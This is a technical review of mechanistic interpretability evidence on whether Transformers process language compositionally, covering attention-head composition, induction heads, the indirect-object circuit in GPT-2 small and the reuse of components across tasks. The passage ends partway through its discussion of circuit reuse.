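# Compositional and systematic representations in Transformers: the evidence from mechanistic interpretability

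## What would count as compositional processing in a Transformer?

A Transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Researchers introduced the design in 2017, and it is now standard for language models. Designers choose the network's layout, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Training adjusts its numerical weights, up to many billions of them, to improve its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out, from those weights and the network's internal activity, what computation the training has produced.

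Researchers would like to use mechanistic interpretability to learn whether a Transformer processes sentences with reusable parts, roughly as a computer program uses variables, or with many patterns that each fit some familiar case. Output alone rarely shows which. Suppose a model completes "John loves Mary. The lover is" with "John", and "Mary loves John. The lover is" with "Mary". It may have identified who loves whom, or it may have repeated the first name in the text, which gives the right answer both times.

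### From a sentence to a prediction

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word and the full stop count as one token each, "John loves Mary. The lover is" has seven. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of numbers, in a table. Each layer updates the vectors at all seven positions, and the model makes its prediction from the final vector at the last position, "is".

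At the start, that vector contains no information about John. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a Transformer with no layers could at best learn which token tends to follow which. Such a model might continue "is" with "a" or "the", whatever came earlier. To predict "John", a model has to move information from the first position to the seventh, and attention heads are the components that do this.

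A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. In the plain account of Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, the query stands for the information that a position needs, the key for what a position has available, and the value for the content that will move if query and key match. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

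$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and the weight $a_{ij}$ depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. The weights are positive and sum to one. Because *j* never exceeds *i*, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. If a head at "is" gives nearly all its weight to "John", it adds a transformed copy of part of the vector at "John" to the vector at "is". The formula has two separable parts. The queries and keys (the QK circuit) determine where the head reads, and the product $W_V W_O$ (the OV circuit) determines what it copies and in what form it writes the copy.

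An MLP layer follows the attention heads in each layer and applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. In the example, an MLP layer might connect "lover" with the verb "loves", but it could not retrieve a name from elsewhere in the sentence.

Neither kind of component overwrites the vector that it reads. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, accordingly write the vector after *L* layers as the embedding plus everything that the components have added since:

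$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

(The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which for these purposes mostly rescales the vector.) This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some component removes it. A final matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. Since the vector is a sum and the final matrix is linear, a researcher can calculate how much each head and each MLP layer contributed directly to the score of "John", which is harder to do in most other networks.

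### Parts, wholes and the challenge of 1988

Compositionality is usually defined as the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but differ in meaning because the parts are combined differently. Systematicity is a property of the person or system that understands such expressions. An English speaker who understands the first sentence can almost certainly understand the second.

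A speaker can use a compositional language without processing it compositionally. Russin and colleagues explain this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates and therefore a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have learned a separate fact for each sentence. The two behave identically on those hundred sentences. Evans thought that one could still tell them apart, either by looking at their internal states or by introducing a new name in a single sentence and checking whether the speaker then understands it with the other nine predicates. Current work on Transformers uses versions of both methods.

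*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, used systematicity to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. It compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Because the expression contains P as a literal part, one operation works for every P and Q. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, even though its label does, and nothing about this pair of nodes implies that the network can also infer C from "C and D". Similarly, a network can have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network could have any collection of abilities, and that gaps should be normal.

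In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, and that one could build networks which have a node for "a stands in relation R to b" only if they also have one for "b stands in relation R to a". They objected that nothing in the architecture makes networks systematic. A defender of networks has to name a mechanism that enforces systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one, symbols with internal structure. Later retellings often turn this objection into the claim that no neural network could be systematic. Russin and colleagues, for instance, present it as a dilemma in which networks either cannot reproduce compositional behaviour at all or, if they do, merely implement a classical symbol system and offer no new explanation. A single systematic network would refute the impossibility claim, but it would not answer the original objection until somebody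 explained why the network was systematic.

David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that the complaint seems to prove too much, because it rests on features that a network has even when it implements a symbol system. Robert Hadley observed in 1997 that one can program a classical machine to be unsystematic, so a classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either. Kenneth Aizawa made a related point, described in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a system can build complex representations from meaningful parts even if the representations it can build are not systematically related. If these replies are right, as they largely seem to be, the architecture was the wrong place to look for a guarantee. A Transformer's architecture allows it to work like either of Evans's speakers, so one has to look inside trained models to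 find out which of them training tends to produce.

### Three things that "composition" means

Papers on Transformers use the word in at least three senses, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

Elhage and colleagues use "composition" for a relation between attention heads in which a later head uses what an earlier head wrote. The later head may use it to form its queries, keys or values, and these cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition. In Q- and K-composition, the earlier head affects where the later one looks. In V-composition, it affects what the later one moves, and the pair acts like a single head with a longer path. These terms describe only how heads are connected. In one of their two-layer models, composed heads could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, even though the text had no meaning to compose.

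Other authors mean the addition of features in one vector. The vector at "John" may be, roughly, the sum of a direction for "name", a direction for "male" and a direction for "start of sentence", even when a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Addition is a weak way of combining things because it ignores order. The embeddings of "John", "loves" and "Mary" have the same sum in "John loves Mary" as in "Mary loves John". Features that include the role, such as John-as-lover and Mary-as-loved, would distinguish the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn found two faults with this solution. First, if the features record only who acts and who is acted on, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same set of features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Second, if Mary-as-agent and Mary-as-patient are both primitive, they are no more related to each other than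 either is to a feature for teacups, so there is no particular reason to expect a system that can represent one to be able to represent the other.

In the third sense, which is the one in the definition, a model is compositional if it builds meanings from the meanings of parts. It might do this through head composition or feature addition, but neither is sufficient to make a model compositional in this sense. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* calls Transformers compositional "in a meaningful sense" because attention breaks the input into token representations and later layers combine them. A Transformer with random weights also does this, so the property cannot distinguish a model that composes meanings from one that has memorised them.

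### Reading a vector and changing it

Three techniques recur in the evidence, and the two lovers are enough to explain them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. A researcher could take several thousand sentences with different names and verbs, collect the vector above "is" at some middle layer for each one, label it with the correct answer, and train the classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information is present at that position and layer. But the model may not use it. The classifier is separate from the model, and the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers have written, including information that no later component uses.

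In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model and measures how much worse the model performs. The simplest way is to multiply a head's output by zero and run the model again. If "John" loses most of its probability, the head mattered for this prediction, but the result doesn't show what the head contributed. It may have carried the name, or it may have done something much more general that every prediction depends on.

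Activation patching is more specific, since it replaces a vector instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on "John loves Mary. The lover is" and stores the vector above "is" at the chosen layer. Then the researcher runs the model on "Mary loves John. The lover is", overwrites the vector at the same position and layer with the stored one, and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. If the answer changes from "Mary" to "John", the stored vector contained something that the later layers use to choose the name. If the answer stays "Mary" even though a probe can read the lover from the stored vector, the model takes its answer from somewhere else.

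The choice of the two sentences matters because, with the pair above, the answer could change even if the model had only passed along the first name in the text. A better source is "Mary is loved by John. The lover is". Mary comes first both here and in "Mary loves John", so a model that only repeated the first name would answer "Mary" to both, and patching between them would change nothing. A switch to "John" would show that the vector carries some information about roles. By repeating such replacements for many components, researchers can map a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a task.

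In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) deliberately created models that contain information they hardly use. They trained T5, a Transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, to turn short sentences into logical forms that state who did what to whom. In some copies they left the encoder alone and weakened the decoder's access to it, for example by scaling the attention through which the decoder reads it down to a quarter. A probe still finds the roles in these copies, but the output hardly depends on them. Cao and Wang then tried several rules of evidence on 41 cases whose true status they knew, including 34 in which the model did not use the representation in question. A rule that treated readable information as used information was wrong about 13 of the 34. Trusting interventions without further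 checks gave 7 errors. Their full procedure, which combines probing with controlled interventions and may return no verdict, gave 1 error. It recognised all 7 cases in which the model did use the representation, but abstained on 6 of the 41. The models and the number of cases are small, but the results measure how often a mistake occurs that people usually discuss in the abstract. They also show that interventions can mislead, for instance by forcing a vector into a state that never occurs when the model runs normally.

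### Four tests

Anyone who says that a Transformer processes something compositionally, in the third sense, should be able to answer four questions about it.

1. Are the parts encoded separately? There should be something in common between the model's vectors for Mary as lover and for Mary as loved, and something in common between John as lover and Mary as lover. A simple check is to train a probe to read the name of the lover and then apply it to the one who is loved. Separate encoding does not require separate neurons. As Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted, whether a representation spreads over many units has no bearing on whether it has meaningful constituents, and two directions in the same vector space would do.

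2. Does the model use them? Patching can answer this where probing cannot. The most convincing result is a selective one, in which replacing only the part of the vector that encodes the name changes the name in the output and leaves the roles as they were. In the normally trained T5, Cao and Wang found that signals linking names to roles were both readable and in use. The verdict held across five training runs and in a larger version of the model. On a part of another benchmark it held in two runs out of three.

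3. Does the same operation serve different contents? This is what the machine with the tape did and the network of labelled nodes did not. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a mind that simplifies conjunctions with one, three or five members and fails on those with two, four or six. The analogue in a Transformer would be one set of heads that finds the lover in sentences about John and Mary, and an unrelated set for everybody else. The outputs might all be correct, and the model would still resemble the speaker who has learned a hundred separate facts. Reuse is presumably a matter of degree here, since a mechanism could serve every common first name and break down on invented ones.

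4. Does it work on new combinations? Cao and Wang's model saw passive sentences in training, and it saw relative clauses, but never the two together. It nevertheless produced the correct logical form for every held-out sentence. Success of this kind is the standard evidence in behavioural research on the subject. McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers in the area and found broad agreement with a definition of compositional behaviour, together with a shared view that the models of that time had not achieved it and a doubt that scale alone would bring it about. But a shortcut can also carry over to new cases, as the first-name rule does to any pair of names, and so the fourth test means most in combination with the second and third.

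All four criteria concern what a given set of trained weights does, and a model may well meet some and fail others. None requires what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, an architecture that is necessarily systematic. The criteria are also much easier to apply to small models than to large ones. Elhage and colleagues worked on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, had 96 layers with both attention and MLP components. Researchers who train a small model from scratch choose its training data, so they know exactly which combinations are new to it. They often cannot say with confidence that a combination is new to a large language model trained on much of the public internet.

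## How do attention heads route and copy information?

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues have no MLP layers, so the attention heads do everything except predict a token from the one directly before it. Researchers can therefore work out what the heads do from their trained weights, not only from examples of the model's behaviour. The method starts by rewriting the formula for a head.

With vectors as columns, which reverses the order of the matrices, the output of a head at position *i* is

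$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

or, for all positions at once,

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes a tensor product. Here it means that $A$ mixes information across positions, while $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at each position independently. The head's output is the same whether it transforms the vectors before or after mixing them.

The attention weights are $A = \text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$, where softmax normalises the scores. The query and key matrices appear only in $A$, and the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ appear only in the other factor, so the QK and OV circuits are separable. If two later positions give "John" the same attention weight, the head copies the same information from "John" to both, even if their queries differ.

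The head as a whole is not linear, because $A$ depends on $x$. Elhage and colleagues get around this by running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and holding them fixed in the second. The scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens (leaving aside layer normalisation), so a researcher can split them into separate contributions.

### Reading and writing in subspaces

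In most of these toy models the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 12 heads in a layer works with 64. A head's matrix $W_O W_V$ is therefore 768 by 768, but everything passing through it must fit into 64 dimensions. The head reads from one small subspace of the residual stream and writes to a small subspace that may be different.

Suppose an earlier component writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads from it through $W_I^2$. Because each component only adds to the stream, the later component receives $W_I^2 W_O^1$ times whatever the earlier one computed, plus contributions from everything else. Elhage and colleagues call the matrix product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ the virtual weights between the two components. These weights act like a direct connection, even across many layers. If they are close to zero, the later component receives almost nothing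 from the earlier one.

A model can use this to keep several pieces of information separate at one position. For example, the vector at "loves" might hold the identity of "loves" in one subspace and that of the previous token, "John", in another. Later heads could read either without disturbing the other. The same paper suggests that a few heads and neurons may delete what earlier components wrote.

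### Testing whether a head copies

Multiplying out a one-layer model gives a sum with one term for each path from the input to the output:

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ is the table of embeddings and $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the scores. The first term doesn't mix positions, so it can only learn pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head and involves three tokens: an earlier token that the head reads, the current token, and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams. The QK circuit scores each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the OV circuit determines how each earlier token changes the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

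The largest entries were mostly about copying. A typical head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to, and attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads can copy words that are tokenised in two ways. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph".

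The OV table $M$ has billions of entries, too many to inspect them all by hand, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to summarise it. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is positive, reading a certain weighted group of tokens makes the head raise the scores of that same group, which could be plural nouns or one word in its different capitalisations. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, the eigenvalues were strongly positive, and manual inspection of the weights supported this result.

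The test has weaknesses, which the paper admits. Take a vocabulary of only two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. But the first column shows that reading the first token lowers that token's own score by 1 and raises the other's by 2, which is the opposite of copying. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal (here 3), and the diagonal holds each token's effect on its own score. So positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own scores on average, but a particular token may still lower its own. It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms, even though no token is repeated.

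### The price of separate halves

Where a head reads is determined independently of what it copies, so it can represent some sets of phrases only by including wrong ones. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head has to read "keep" from both "in" and "at", and then raise the scores of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the present token, so it raises both words in both places, which also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head can represent a function of three tokens only as a product, $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, with no factor that links the present token $b$ to the predicted token $c$.

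Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy. Other heads could correct them, as could MLP layers in a normal model. The errors bear on Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 demand for a mechanism that makes it impossible to have one ability without the related ones. A single attention head has something of the kind, because its structure forces it to treat new pairings of familiar parts like the old ones. In this case the new pairings are wrong, so separate, reusable parts are useful only if the model can also control which ones go together.

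### How heads use each other's output

With a second layer, heads can use the output of earlier heads. In Q- and K-composition, an earlier head's output shapes a later head's query or keys, which allows attention patterns that no single layer could produce. In V-composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, so two heads that each attend to the previous token would together move information two positions forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, the product of the two heads' OV matrices.

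They measure composition with virtual weights. For K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is high if $h_2$ forms its keys from the subspace that $h_1$ writes to. Measures for Q- and V-composition replace the first matrix with the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ and with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. Since even random matrices overlap a little, the researchers subtract the amount that chance would produce.

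In the two-layer model studied most closely, a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token had strong K-composition with several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If the text contains "A B" and then another "A", they predict "B".

In the token sequence A B C A, the previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity into a separate subspace of the vector at the next position. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the last position from the token there, A, and its keys from the subspace that the first head wrote to.

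| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the first head | Does the key match the query for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start marker | No |
| 2 | B | A | Yes |
| 3 | C | B | No |
| 4 | A | C | No |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, B, which raises B's logit. The attention score from position $n$ to position $j$ contains a term $t_n^\top W\, t_{j-1}$, where $t_n$ represents the token at position $n$. This term is large when the tokens at positions $n$ and $j-1$ are the same. The first head produces the shift from $j$ to $j-1$. If nothing matches, the induction head attends to the start marker and has hardly any effect.

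Separating reading from copying helps here because the match depends on A and the copy depends on B, so the mechanism doesn't need a stored fact about A and B as a pair. The random-token test mentioned earlier supports this. Elhage and colleagues repeated a random sequence three times, and the induction heads still read the token after the earlier occurrence of the present one. The heads' weights also fitted the explanation, with strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. For the narrow task of repeating a sequence, one operation therefore works on any content, including combinations the model has never seen. A one-layer model has no comparable operation because it can only look up learned triples.

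Elhage and colleagues originally reported no significant Q- or V-composition in this model. They later found a bug in a software library behind their composition figure. The code had measured, roughly, how much an induction head's query reads from the same subspace that the earlier head writes to, which picks out induction and filters out other composition. The corrected figure still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition overall. In particular, two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that reads the last several tokens.

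Separate evidence supports the claim about V-composition. When the researchers held all attention weights fixed and removed every path that runs through two heads in succession, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. This test does not measure the effect of Q-composition, which works by changing the attention weights.

### Induction heads in larger models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provided the first evidence beyond toy models, studying 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Reading the mechanism from the weights was not feasible in models with MLP layers, so the paper defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying).

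Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied changed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared, and at the same time the models became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the prediction loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at predicting repeated phrases such as "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". This kind of mistake is what we would expect from a mechanism that applies the same rule regardless of content.

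Two interventions showed that the link between induction heads and in-context learning was more than a coincidence, at least in small models. First, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before it, which is normally the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the improvement in in-context learning, which they otherwise never do. Second, the researchers removed individual heads from trained models and found that in small attention-only models, nearly all of the benefit of context came from induction heads. They had no such ablations for their largest models and called the evidence there correlational.

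*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided some causal evidence for larger models. It reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on a synthetic prediction task. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

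Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the two-head circuit works differently in GPT-2, an older language model that stores each token's position in the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifted forward by one, to attend to the token that came next. This mechanism relies on Q-composition, and the toy models could not have learned it because they kept positions out of the residual stream. The scarcity of Q-composition in a two-layer model may therefore be weak evidence about Transformers in general.

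Larger models also have more than one induction head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with an added component dedicated to copying had only 4, and copied better. Copying by itself is spread across even more heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. The model's copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removal. Prefix matching therefore distinguishes induction heads better than copying does. This is consistent with the model in which 10 of 12 heads copied but none were induction heads.

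MLP layers may contribute to copying too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with near-perfect prefix matching in eight small open models. Removing the best one harmed copying, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater harm. In the smallest model, the measure of copying fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. The MLP layer may be part of the copying circuit, or removing a whole layer may damage the model generally.

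The contrast between a rule and a table of statistics is less sharp than it looks in the toy example. Strict match-and-copy requires nearly all attention to go to exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that with softer attention, the same two-layer circuit can blend evidence from exact and partial matches, much as older statistical language models did to cope with rare phrases. The proof does not show that trained models have learned to do this.

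In large models, a query or key may contain many features, so matching need not involve tokens. Two newer methods extend the QK analysis to this case. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains an attention pattern through interactions between features at the two positions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint space of queries and keys into small, interpretable subspaces. A head attends strongly where the features of the query and key align in one of these subspaces.

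### Copying words and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues noticed that some induction heads in their largest model did more than repeat text. One attended to the corresponding words of an earlier sentence in another language. Another handled lines such as "July lion" or "blue cherry", each followed by a number that labelled its type (a month and an animal, a colour and a fruit, and so on). It directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also met the strict definition of an induction head when tested on random tokens. A natural guess was that they match and copy abstract features the way simpler heads match and copy tokens.

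Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested this guess on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head's output just before such a word raises the probability of the word's second token, the head has probably carried the whole word and not only the next token. The heads that did this best had little overlap with the heads that were best at copying random tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", the word-copying heads read its last token, where models tend to collect the meaning of a word, while the token-copying heads read its first.

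The researchers then removed each group of heads separately. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b (an open model from Meta) got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but kept the other abilities. It could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, presumably because either group can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, and another model rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two groups was less clear in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9b.

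Activation patching showed what the concept heads carry. Feucht and colleagues recorded the output of these heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". They then patched function vector heads, which other researchers had found to carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. This time the language of the answer changed but its meaning did not. The model therefore holds the concept and the output language separately enough that researchers can replace either one alone, as a compositional account predicts. However, the effect was strongest with about 80 concept heads out of the model's 1,024, so this route is much more diffuse than the pair of heads in the toy model.

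The OV matrices of these heads are informative even when the heads are not run. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the matrices of the top 80 concept heads and applied the sum to the model's vectors for single words. They then tested whether arithmetic on the transformed vectors solved analogies, for example whether Athens − Greece + China came closest to Beijing. Accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrices of the token heads did better on spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The heads evidently read from subspaces in which meaning and written form are partly separate. However, the researchers did the subtraction themselves, and the experiment does not show that the model ever does it.

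### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or fuzzier versions of them, might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning includes few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) seemed to confirm the idea. Removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the best prefix matching harmed few-shot performance far more than removing random heads did.

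Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models and reached a different conclusion. The top 2% of each kind hardly overlapped. But each kind also scored higher than most heads on the measure used to identify the other, so an experiment that removes induction heads tends to remove some heads that do both. When they left the top function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads that were not induction heads still reduced it severely. On the older measure, the gap in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. Much of the disagreement thus came from using "in-context learning" for both the ability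 measured by few-shot accuracy and the one measured by this loss gap.

During training, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed from function vector heads into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract function vector mechanism.

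Testing whether a model needs this stepping stone requires interfering with training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model and excluded from the training loss any token that it could have predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below that of a normally trained one. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, against 12 in the normal model, and the abrupt change in training did not occur. Excluding the same number of tokens at random left copying almost intact over the 5,000 steps of that comparison.

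The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of a new country, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues made sure it did not, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%, which shows that part of the normal model's apparent skill had been copying. Both models acquired few-shot learning at about the same point in training, and function vector heads formed in the altered model too.

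These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run per condition, though runs with other random seeds and at 2.8 billion parameters support it. The method also weakened prefix matching without eliminating it. Some prefix matching may arise even without training the heads that do it. When the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer with previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The experiment shows that a model can learn tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying, but not whether it needs a small amount of prefix matching.

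## Do models reuse the same routing parts for different tasks?

An induction head works on any repeated sequence, but a model might still use different heads for each kind of task, such as one set for choosing between people in a story and another for choosing between objects on a table. If the same heads do the same job in both tasks, they work more like a subroutine in a program, and success in one task gives some reason to expect success in the other.

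### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a circuit comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the indirect object, here "Mary", than to the subject in 99.3% of cases.

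To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes only a head's effect on one chosen destination. They took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. Working backwards from the final scores, they found 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Writes to the vector at | Reads from | Passes on |
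|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | which token came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the same position, by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid the first "John" |
| Name-mover | "to" | "Mary" | the name itself, which raises its score |
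| Negative name-mover | "to" | "Mary" | the same name with the opposite sign, which lowers its score |
| Backup name-mover | "to" | varies | the name, mainly when the name-movers are missing |

Together, these heads find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and copy the remaining one. The circuit uses all three kinds of head composition. The induction heads form their keys from the output of the previous-token heads (K-composition). The S-inhibition heads move information that the duplicate-token and induction heads have already moved once (V-composition). Their output then changes the queries of the name-movers (Q-composition), which would otherwise attend more to the first "John".

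The S-inhibition heads receive mostly a position, not a name. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with their output from sentences with a different position signal. This had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8%. The signal is therefore something like a pointer, which works equally well for any name.

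The circuit does not fully explain how the model does the task. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with averages, the gap between the scores of the two names was still 87% of its original size. But they also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst groups they found produced a discrepancy almost as large as the original gap. They did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model fails the task without them.

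The rule also finds the indirect object only because the subject happens to be the repeated name, not because of who gives or receives. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not increase the errors. GPT-2 small has a reusable way of picking out a name, but the circuit is not evidence that the model represents who gives something to whom.

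### The same heads in a second task

Ten thousand indirect-object sentences built from a few templates still test only one task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared it with a task that looks unrelated. The prompt describes, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 small did badly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after checking that it also contained the indirect-object circuit.

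In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads connect "pencil" in the question with its earlier occurrence. Heads that the paper calls content gatherers then bring information about the pencil to the last position. There it affects the queries of the mover heads, which copy "blue". When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give.

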